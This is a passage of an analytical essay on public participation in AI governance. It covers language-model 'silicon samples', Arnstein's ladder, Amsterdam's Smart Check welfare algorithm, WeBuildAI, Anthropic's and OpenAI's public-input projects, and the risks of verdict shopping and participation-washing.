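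The models' answers to a question about what life is like for the group were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", whereas a blind person would probably have talked about immigration itself.

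Wang and colleagues attribute this to online text, which rarely identifies its author's background. When a phrase such as "a blind person" does appear, the writer is often describing someone else. Using a name associated with a group instead of naming the group made some answers more like those of its members, but didn't remove the problem.

The models in this study date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. The effect also disappeared when the task was to judge whether a comment was toxic, a task closer to checking a photograph's tags than to describing one's life. Misportrayal is therefore a bigger risk when a developer asks open questions about how an algorithm would affect people, such as what a refused loan would mean for a disabled applicant.

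### Opinions about something new

A language model learns from text written before its training ended, but a developer wants to know what people will think of a system they haven't yet encountered. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) call one form of this problem "value lock-in". Their example is a model trained before 2018, which would not have predicted the rise in social media users' privacy concerns from March of that year.

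Language models trained on old data can sometimes predict new choices. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, yet its predictions matched 89% of participants' votes in the 2020 election. But party loyalties had changed little in a year, and both parties were familiar.

Peng and colleagues' more worrying finding concerns people's tendency to accept preselected options. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, which the model's training data probably described, but not in a newly designed one. A developer who checked a simulation only against famous studies could therefore become far too confident in it.

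The twins' responses were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. If the hospital used such twins to decide whether applicants would tolerate its image tagger, the results would be biased in the tagger's favour. A similar bias could affect many studies of public attitudes to AI.

Language models also lack first-hand experience. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on Zhang's study, that an agent can discuss a shampoo at length without ever having used it. Similarly, a model can write fluently about losing a job opportunity because of a photograph, but it can only draw on other people's accounts, and there may be none if the system is new.

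### Piloting and validation

Argyle and colleagues suggested a more modest use of silicon samples, to try out questions before paying people to answer them. One of their studies cost $29. The bank could run five versions of its postcode question through a model, drop those that produced confused answers, and put the rest to real people. The survey would then give the bank a chance to notice if the model's answers had been misleading. Wang and colleagues also accept simulation as a supplement, including when a study would expose participants to distressing material.

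Using synthetic answers as evidence requires more care. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers should validate them explicitly and not treat them as direct substitutes for human answers. The bank could ask 200 customers about several features of its credit model, including postcodes, and compare their answers with the simulation's and with a simple demographic table. If the simulation matched the customers' answers better than the table did, the bank could cautiously use it for similar questions. Matching overall percentages would not be enough, because a simulation can do that and still predict individuals poorly, as *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) notes.

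The bank should also commit to its method in advance. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how the results of silicon samples depend on researchers' choices, such as the model, its settings and the amount of demographic detail. Changing these choices until the results are welcome is even easier than with a human crowd, because a rerun costs only a few dollars.

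### What accurate prediction would leave out

Flattening, misportrayal and exaggerated group differences are prediction errors, so better models or richer data could remove them. Better prediction could also help with new systems, but a developer would still need to ask some real people to check whether the predictions were right.

Agnew and colleagues object to replacing human participants with models, however accurate the models are. They reviewed 16 proposals for doing so, most of which were presented as faster and half as a way to get more diverse data. They argue that participation should also give people power over what developers build. A participant can withhold her data, drop out, complain to the developer, or report an abuse to a regulator or newspaper. If a model replaces her, she loses these powers and the developer gains more control. They say that if people would rather not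 take part, the developer should find that out by asking them.

This objection is weaker against replacing crowd workers than against replacing applicants or their representatives, because crowd workers have no vote on the hospital's decision and most will never apply for a job there. But they can refuse the task, or write that the hospital shouldn't analyse photographs at all and tell a journalist if it ignores them. Replacing them with a language model would remove these small powers.

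Suppose a future model could perfectly predict every loan applicant's opinion, and it predicted that 70% would accept the bank's use of postcodes. If the bank wanted only an estimate of opinion, it would have no reason to run a survey. But none of the applicants, including the 70%, would have agreed to the rule. The other 30% would have had no chance to bargain for an exemption or a right of appeal, and might not know that the bank had counted their objections.

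## Participation that can change a decision

Participatory oversight lets affected people or their representatives change the decision, so applicants who object to the bank's postcode rule would have a chance to bargain over it. Organisers use words such as "consultation", "co-design" and "engagement" for many different arrangements, some of which give people no power. A reader can tell them apart by asking a few practical questions.

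### Six tests

Suppose the bank invites 20 people whom it has refused credit to meet its developers. These questions would show how much the meeting could achieve:

- Who sets the question? If the bank asks only how to group postcodes, the applicants can't object to using them.
- Who takes part, and who chooses them? The bank could pick 20 friendly people, hold a lottery among everyone it has refused, or let a debt-advice charity nominate them.
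- What do they learn? They need to know how many people each rule would turn away, preferably from someone the bank doesn't employ.
- Do they discuss the question with one another? A person who thinks her refusal was bad luck may learn that six others from her street had the same experience.
- Can they say no, either to one feature of the system or to the whole of it?
- Must the bank answer them, in writing and with reasons?

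A veto matters most when the two sides disagree. If the bank must stop using postcodes until the applicants agree, it has a reason to make them an offer.

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the American government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published an article in 1969 that ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Her ranking is a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called all three tokenism. Placation lets people advise while officials keep the right to decide. The top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The hospital's crowd test would rank no higher than consultation.

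The political scientist Archon Fung later described participation by three features: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have. Unlike Arnstein, he didn't think more power was always better. Twenty applicants with a veto but only an hour to study the credit model might make a worse decision than twenty advisers with a month. Fung's approach can show that a scheme is strong in one respect and weak in another, but Arnstein's ladder is harder for an organiser to evade, because on the ladder good discussion can't make up for a lack of power.

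### Participation-washing

Mona Sloane and colleagues popularised the term "participation-washing" for schemes that use people's involvement to make a system look more legitimate than it is. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the distinction Sloane and colleagues draw between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Labelling images for a fee is participation as work. It improves the system but gives the worker no say in what the system is for.

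In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues describe how varied participatory projects are. In one, Mechanical Turk workers use a tool called Turkopticon to rate the requesters who hire them and to support one another. This gives the workers some influence over their own conditions, which they lack when they answer a requester's questions about somebody else's algorithm. Birhane and colleagues also treat abstaining as a possible form of participation, so an organiser shouldn't assume that people who stay away have no opinion.

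The evidence suggests that most projects stay on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Corbett and others applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most of it informed or consulted people. Delgado and others reviewed more than 80 papers and also found mostly consultation, often with stand-ins for the people affected. Many projects began after developers had made the main technical choices.

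Consultation isn't dishonest in itself. The hospital could truthfully say that 90 people had checked its image tagger, but a claim that the public had approved the tagger would be participation-washing.

Some projects give participants a larger role. Elmqvist and colleagues cite one in which contributors, many without formal training, helped to build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. They also produced new datasets and tests. Speakers had a reason to take part because commercial developers had largely neglected those languages.

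### An atlas of 131 projects

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) assembled an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. To qualify, a project needed an AI system and a documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about it; user testing alone didn't count.

Communities led 39 of the projects. Another 26 involved co-design, 22 involved participatory governance, and only six were public consultations. These results look much better than those in reviews of published research, mainly because Mushkani's entry rule excluded many projects that would rank low on the ladder. The atlas therefore can't show what share of all AI projects give people real influence.

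It does show where in a system's life people took part. A project can appear in several rows of this table:

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

People helped define the problem in 65% of the projects but helped develop the model in only 7%. The low figure isn't necessarily a failing, because loan applicants can decide whether a bank may use postcodes without writing code. But developers also make value choices while building a model, such as which kind of error to reduce, and few of these projects seem to have involved outsiders at that stage.

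The documentation is uneven. Every record has at least two sources, and Mushkani gave 98 records the top grade for evidence and 25 the lowest. Mushkani also marked 61 as needing caution or further review. Only 29 records give an end date, but 79 of the projects are still active. The sources come from 107 web domains, many belonging to small organisations whose pages may disappear.

A more serious problem is that a well-documented meeting may have changed nothing. Mushkani proposes that each record name the decisions participants influenced and explain how. Without those details, a reader can confirm that people took part but not that they influenced any decision.

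The atlas is also geographically skewed. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so a village cooperative that recorded its work in Tamil would have been much harder to find than a European city with a public register.

### Objections that official records leave out

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that participation often changes little because public agencies have to document it. Agencies count meetings, sort comments by topic and file reports. A request for clearer letters fits easily into this system, but a demand not to build the algorithm doesn't and tends to drop out of the record. They call this the legibility trap, after the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify social life to administer it.

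They examined 22 documents about three American cases. One was Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect. The county said it had sought the community's views through various meetings, including six about the project. The people named in its evaluation were staff, service providers, advocates, funders and a judge. None of the documents showed that families scored by the tool had taken part. Other researchers had heard affected families object that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger, but the official documents didn't record the county considering this objection.

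Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents campaigned against it for years. At a hearing in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance now requires a hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

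Oakland, California, gave residents more power. Its city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped:

- The law provided for a refusal before any particular dispute began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
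- The police had to justify the technology, so residents didn't have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents they had requested.

The four conditions are useful, but the theory goes further than three cases can support. An agency's documents don't record everything that influenced it. Pandey and Saxena say that a single well-designed project that achieved real accountability without outside legal authority would refute their argument. They report finding none in the research they reviewed, but that research covers only projects somebody studied. In Detroit, the council overruled opposition that was already on the record, so better records would not have given the residents more votes.

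Pandey and Saxena criticise Allegheny County for treating professionals as "the community", but professionals can add something that affected people lack. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues worked in a Dutch city with eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. Together they mapped a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. They found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't reveal, including the risk that people couldn't contest a wrong decision.

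A welfare claimant may know that something has gone wrong without knowing which law or database caused it. A Dutch municipal ombudsman can investigate, and the municipality has to cooperate. But an ombudsman can't say how much intrusion a claimant would accept in return for faster payments, so a sound scheme would include both claimants and ombudsmen.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would select welfare applications for investigation, and it tried to include nearly everyone in the process. Investigators could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced, and a mistaken flag could delay money that someone needed for food. The best account of what followed is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse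 Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

The city already had an official body to speak for claimants, the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) allowed it up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for people covered by the welfare laws, and the rest were for candidates from organisations that represented them. The council could give advice unasked, and the city executive had to weigh that advice expressly. The executive also had to ensure that members, some of whom might be criticising the office that paid their benefits, didn't suffer as claimants because of their work on the council.

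City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met its members twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that using age and some other variables as signs of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. Because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council considered the intrusion into everyone's privacy disproportionate.

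The city accepted part of this advice, reducing the number of variables and removing age and others that might lead to discrimination. It rejected the main recommendation and carried on with the algorithm. On Arnstein's ladder this is placation, because the council could improve the algorithm but couldn't prevent it.

City officials also chose what "fair" would mean. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depended on that choice. These are figures for the first version of the model:

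| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear a similar burden of needless investigations. That aim is reasonable, but claimants might have preferred another, and Rahwan wanted affected groups to negotiate this kind of choice.

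The developers then gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, until the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In spring and summer 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag people with Dutch nationality. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

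The city said the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports found that investigations rose while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. The journalists' version is more convincing because they published their method and obtained the pilot's results from the city, which ran the journalists' tests on its own data. They also point out that a higher threshold for flagging people could have fixed the excess investigations, though not the new bias.

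In November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. By then the city had spent roughly half a million euros.

The claimants' representatives had therefore rightly recommended ending the project about 20 months before it ended, but it ended because of the pilot's results, de Zwart's advice and the political risk of defending a biased system, not because of their recommendation. They did influence the choice of variables, and the city's description of participation as playing a "crucial role" in development is fair in that respect.

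Amsterdam also doesn't fit the legibility trap well. The city's public account quite clearly records the council's demand to stop and the reasons for it. The council failed because nobody had to obey it, not because officials had filtered out its objection.

A veto would have spared those 1,600 applicants the pilot but left the existing method in place, and the city had found in tests that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that cancelling Smart Check meant going back to a biased process. Asked about the same point, Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said her group had always called the old system discriminatory. If representatives can block only new tools, a veto preserves whatever officials did before, so they also need the power to force a review of existing practice.

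A milder rule might have worked better than a veto. It could have required the executive to stop work on any system the Participation Council advised against until the elected city council had debated the advice and voted. Instead, city councillors learned about the project in the month officials had set for the pilot to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

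In January 2024, the city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that it wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone isn't evidence of retaliation. But for the next year claimants had no official council, and the city consulted their organisations without an ordinance governing how it did so.

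Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) replaced the old council with one of six to twelve members that gets more help from city staff. The executive chose all the first members, and former council members could not join. The executive must weigh the new council's advice but can still reject it. An October 2025 amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), requires claimants and their organisations to hold at least six seats, so other people may fill up to half of a full council. The government that claimants are supposed to check still largely decides whether they have an official voice and who speaks for them.

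### A food charity's allocation rule

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, people's preferences went directly into an algorithm. The charity collects surplus food, which volunteers drive to organisations such as food pantries. Staff may have hundreds of organisations to choose from for each donation. One pantry may be close to the donor, while another serves a poorer area or hasn't received anything for weeks.

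*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for the people involved to share this choice. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. Software used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reused the data, reports 18 modelled participants. They were donors, volunteers, staff, and representatives of organisations that received food. The models used eight facts, including travel time, local poverty, the organisation's size and the time since its last donation.

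These models had a much stronger basis in people's answers than those built from the Moral Machine, where a typical user gave about 14. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food project, report that many of its participants answered up to 100 comparisons and did so very thoughtfully. The resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

The voting rule was the Borda count, which rewards options that many people find acceptable. Suppose ten of the 18 models rank three pantries in the order A, B, C, and the other eight rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first. But with two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 26 points, ahead of A with 20 and C with 8, so the majority gets its second choice.

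The participants' models voted for them, much as the predicted jurors did in jury learning, but these participants had helped build the models and knew what they were for. IFOW's *WeBuildAI*, a summary by a British institute that studies work, reports that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. We Count's *WeBuildAI*, a Canadian summary, adds that the process made the allocation fairer, taught participants about algorithms, and exposed inconsistencies in the charity staff's earlier decisions. These are the designers' own findings from one small organisation, but they are better evidence of influence than a count of meetings.

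The project does less well on who takes part. The people who eat the food had no models, so the pantries represented them. A pantry's manager probably knows what her visitors need, but she also wants donations for her own pantry. The vote also decides only where each donation goes, not whether the charity should use an algorithm. And a model can't account for a concern outside its eight facts, such as whether a pantry has a working refrigerator.

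*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the same kind of vote in AI systems assembled from many people's models. Each contributor's model would rank the options, and the Borda count would combine the rankings. The researchers say they haven't done this, and that they assembled and ran their test systems centrally. Contributors therefore had no vote in those systems, though contributing may have given them a claim to a say.

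### Public input into Claude's principles

Asking the public about a general-purpose chatbot is harder, because it affects far more people than a food charity does and in many more ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", which was then a list of principles. The model compares possible answers to a question, judges which one better fits a principle, and learns from those judgments, so whoever writes the principles influences how the model behaves.

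The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant voted on only about 3% of the statements.

Polis doesn't let users reply to one another, so participants couldn't argue or ask for explanations. But they could propose new ideas to other people, which crowd workers answering a fixed questionnaire can't do.

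The software found two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers kept statements that both groups supported. They merged similar ideas and rewrote them as principles. About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The organisers left out statements on whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, because the groups disagreed about them. The method therefore doesn't settle the disputes for which people most need a procedure.

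Anthropic then trained one small research model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable, though the evidence comes from a single comparison.

The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the project on respect for disability rights. Participants could point to this as a change to a widely used system, but Anthropic decided which of their principles to adopt and had no duty to explain why it left out the others.

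In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay on how Claude should think and behave. It said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The experts may well have improved the essay, but they weren't selected to represent the public, as the 1,000 participants had been. The change from a list to an essay also makes it harder to trace what became of a particular public contribution.

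### OpenAI's survey of model behaviour

In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published the results of its own project on "collective alignment", which compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

More than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked a model's possible answers to requests on which people's values might differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI used the participants' reasons to draft possible changes to the Model Spec.

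Ranking actual answers can reveal disagreements that a vote on general principles would miss. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be "balanced" but disagree about which of two answers is more balanced. But the participants didn't write the proposed changes or vote on them. OpenAI's staff, with help from its models, had to infer from the participants' rankings what new rule would satisfy them.

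OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It declined, for example, to let its models produce political content tailored to particular people, because this could enable targeted persuasion on a large scale. By publishing such reasons, it did more to answer its participants than Amsterdam's rules required of the city, but it did so voluntarily and could stop.

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users under 18 to its Model Spec after consulting outside experts. Expert advice makes sense for subjects such as adolescent mental health, but the rules affect teenagers and their parents.

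OpenAI may also have been right about political content. A company shouldn't adopt a dangerous rule just because a survey favours it, and political persuasion could harm people who never took part in the survey. But OpenAI made the decision alone, and participants who wanted a different rule couldn't appeal to anyone outside the company. In Oakland, by contrast, the police need an elected council's approval before they can buy a camera.

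## What is gained and lost by simulating participation

A paid crowd could check a single update to an image tagger within a week, whereas nobody would set up a body like Oakland's privacy commission for that task. But the workers couldn't stop the developer from releasing the update.

### Cost

Van Berkel and colleagues paid 90 crowd workers $4 each, or $360 in all, to help determine which facts a model of reoffending should use. Mini-publics cost far more. According to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*, a citizens' assembly on a land dispute in Petaluma, California, ran for five weekends and cost $450,000, or 1,250 times as much. Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for its assembly, but private money, help from nonprofits and volunteered staff time brought the total value to nearly $500,000.

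These sums don't buy the same thing, and a crowd is cheaper partly because the workers get little teaching. The $360 excludes the platform's commission, the researchers' time and the work of programming the chat bot, which the researchers found far from trivial. It also bought only about 36 hours of people's attention. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, describes in its *Frequently asked questions* a local assembly in which about 50 people spend 32 hours learning, discussing and deciding. Those 1,600 hours would cost $18,400 at van Berkel and colleagues' benchmark of $11.50 an hour. The organisers also have to pay for recruitment, a venue, meals, facilitators and experts' expenses.

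Some forms of participation cost less than a citizens' assembly. Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* describes juries, in which about 12 to 30 people meet for two to seven days, as relatively inexpensive by comparison. Connected by Data (2024), which organised a People's Panel on AI around a summit, says such a panel costs a small share of an event's total budget. Amsterdam spent roughly half a million euros on a welfare algorithm that it then abandoned, so a jury that persuaded the city to stop early might have saved more than it cost. Although juries are too expensive to hold for every software update, the expense is a poor reason to skip one before a city adopts a system that can delay people's benefits.

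### Speed and use before release

Mini-publics are also slow. An OECD review found that 48% of those with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. Citizens' juries and panels then met for an average of 4.1 days spread over five weeks. A jury with 12 weeks of preparation would therefore take about four months to reach a verdict. A faulty credit model that wrongly refused 100 people a week would refuse 1,700 in that time.

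A developer can consult a crowd much faster than it can consult the public. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a spoken AI interviewer conducted more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. At that speed, a developer could find a fault, correct it and have a new crowd check the correction within a working week.

A developer can consult a crowd before release, when a mistake hasn't yet hurt anyone and is easier to fix. Participation can also happen early. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected about a year before the pilot began. The main advantage of a crowd is that the developer can consult it again after every change, whereas a council of volunteers would soon run out of time.

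### Repeating the test

One assembly produces one verdict, and nobody knows whether another 50 people would have reached the same one. Van Berkel's team used a bot to give the same task to 20 groups and 30 individuals, which let them discover that the format changed the verdict on race. Twenty assemblies at Petaluma's price would cost $9 million. The team also published the bot's code, so others can repeat the experiment.

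However, cheap repetition also lets a developer shop for a verdict, because under the five-phase method she and the other overseers choose the question, can change the crowd and rerun the task, and decide when to stop. Suppose a biased image tagger has a 30% chance of passing any one panel of workers, and the panels are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

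On average, the developer would need only 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, panels to get a pass, which would cost $1,200 at $360 each. She wouldn't have to lie, or even know that she was doing anything wrong. After each failure she could sincerely decide that the workers had been too young or had misunderstood the instructions, and she would probably examine a pass less critically.

Real panels from one platform would share many attitudes, so they wouldn't be fully independent and the 83% would be lower. But a developer could raise it again by changing the mix of workers or softening the question. Public authorities can also seek favorable advice, by appointing friendly members or convening a second assembly, but a second assembly would cost a great deal and journalists would probably notice.

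### Preventing verdict shopping

One remedy is for the developer to register the design in advance, in a dated public plan that states the question, the mix of workers, the number of panels and the pass mark. Political scientists already do this. For *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann registered a survey of 1,200 people, received 1,308 responses, and then repeated the analysis with only the first 1,200 and got similar results. Because the plan was public, readers could see that the extra responses hadn't produced the finding.

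A registered plan can also make repetition useful. Suppose the developer commits to running five panels and releasing the tagger only if at least three pass it. The biased tagger, with its 30% chance of passing each panel, would be released about 16% of the time, compared with 30% under a single panel and 83% if one favourable verdict out of five were enough. A sound tagger with a 90% chance of passing each panel would be released 99% of the time.

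Registration doesn't stop a developer from registering ten plans and mentioning only the one that worked, so she must also publish every run for readers to judge the whole set. Crowd platforms keep records of the tasks they pay for, and an auditor could compare these with the published list. A sound tagger would pass at most one panel of five about once in 2,000 attempts, so one pass and four failures would strongly suggest a problem with the tagger.

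The third remedy is to have someone other than the developer recruit the crowd and run the task. Van Berkel and colleagues cite a review of 19 tools for predicting reoffending. For most of the tools, only one or two American studies had examined their validity, and the tools' own developers had often done those studies. A recruitment firm that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to please the developer, so a regulator could assign firms at random.

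These remedies make the answer more reliable, but the developer can still choose a question that suits her. If she registers the question "Are these tags acceptable in a hiring tool?", five honest panels will answer it without considering whether a hospital should analyse applicants' photographs at all. A regulator could require every task to let panels reject the analysis altogether.

### Privacy for unpopular views

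People may speak more freely to a bot than to a room full of people. In face-to-face interviews about race, people tend to give answers they think the interviewer's group would approve of. In van Berkel's experiment, where workers appeared under names such as "Turker56", some disclosed highly personal experiences, including criminal ones. The researchers found no sign that workers' private votes contradicted what they said in the chat. Someone with a juvenile conviction could tell a bot, without her neighbours finding out, why courts should ignore such records.

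Members of an assembly can vote by secret ballot, but they still have to argue in front of one another. Crowd workers can answer anonymously, but that makes it hard for them to meet afterwards to compare experiences or start a campaign. For a contested question, organisers can combine privacy with discussion by holding private votes before and after an assembly's discussion, which members could cast on their phones.

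### Whether the public trusts the result

A company that has consulted a crowd may want credit for it. Researchers use the term "perceived legitimacy" for people's acceptance of a process's authority, which is separate from whether the process deserves that authority. Experiments suggest that an organiser can increase perceived legitimacy without giving anyone more power.

Fulay and colleagues tested this with 181 Prolific workers, who voted on three workplace policies, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some of them then explored a chart of other participants' predicted views and heard recordings of those people describing their lives. The researchers had arranged in advance for everyone to see a result that went against their own vote, and had selected the people on the chart so that their average view matched that result.

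Among workers who hadn't taken the AI interview, those who saw the chart trusted the result more, by 0.71 standard deviations. If trust followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the chart trusted the result more than about three quarters of those who didn't. The chart had no clear effect on which policies people supported, so changed policy views don't explain the higher trust. One participant who saw the chart was pleased that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else", although no votes counted toward the result. Another, who hadn't seen it, correctly suspected that the process was "rigged".

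The researchers fixed the results for a good reason, to study how people come to accept fair decisions they dislike. Some of the increased trust may also have been reasonable, since the recordings came from real people and helped participants understand the other side. But a developer could use the same display to win trust for a decision she had already made. The effect was much smaller, about 0.18 standard deviations, among people who had taken the AI interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and resented losing.

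Citizens' panels can bring similar credit even when the authorities ignore them. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, described an invented decision on a basic income to 1,309 Irish citizens. The decision always went against the reader's own view, and the researchers varied how the authorities had reached it. People rated its fairness, and their willingness to accept it, from 0 to 10:

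| Change to the process | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a mini-public whose advice the authorities follow | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding a mini-public whose advice they reject | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Authorities who rejected the advice still gained nearly half of the increase in perceived fairness, although people were not significantly more willing to accept the decision. Governments often reject such advice. Germann and colleagues report that the French government turned down 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. Ignoring a mini-public can also reduce political support, as it did in a study Germann cites.

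People also care who sits on a panel, if they are told. In Germann's later experiment, also in Ireland, adding a representative mini-public raised perceived fairness by about 60% of a standard deviation. The gain fell by about half when people learned that the panel had five percentage points too many university graduates, and disappeared when they learned that it had 20 points too many people who had initially disagreed with them. Real panels often have biases of this size, but the Irish media have rarely discussed them. A developer who announces that "90 members of the public" checked her tagger, without mentioning that most had degrees, may therefore keep credit that she would lose if she disclosed it.

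Involving ordinary people doesn't always make a decision more acceptable. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 American Facebook users to judge decisions to remove posts or leave them up, each attributed at random to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the experts' legitimacy about 1.7 points higher than the jury's on a scale with a 20-point range, and there was no clear difference between the jury and the algorithm. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had supposedly made it.

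In a British survey covered by Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025), 52% said the public should be consulted before public services use AI, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts. People may want a say in whether a service uses AI and still prefer trained people to judge individual cases.

These experiments show that people's trust in a process is weak evidence that the process deserves it, and participation-washing depends on this. None of them compared a crowd test with real participation, so they don't show how much people would trust a crowd test. A crowd test that the developer describes honestly can deserve trust as evidence about a product, as a crash test can.

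### Crowd workers' pay and standing

Crowd work is often badly paid. *Addressing Repetition in Crowdsourcing* (van Berkel, Schneiders and Jacobsen, 2022) cites an analysis of 3.8 million Mechanical Turk tasks in which workers earned an average of $3.13 an hour and only 4.2% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Pan and colleagues give the median as $1.77. Workers also spend unpaid time looking for tasks, and requesters rejected 12.8% of submitted tasks. The analysis dates from 2018, so current rates may differ.

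Researchers who study public attitudes tend to pay more. Fulay and colleagues paid $10 an hour. The $4 fee in the reoffending experiment was based on an estimate of 20 minutes, but the task took 23.7 on average, so workers earned about $10.13 an hour, below the $11.50 benchmark. Paying those 90 workers $20 an hour would have cost about $711, still a tiny fraction of an assembly's budget. A crowd's cost advantage therefore doesn't depend on low pay, and there is some evidence that better pay improves the quality of answers.

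It is hard to give crowd workers a say in overseeing an algorithm. The developer who hires them can reject their answers and withhold payment, so they have a reason not to condemn her product. Nobody seems to have measured how often workers hold back criticism for this reason, but a developer could mostly remove the concern by promising to pay for every completed task, whatever the workers conclude.

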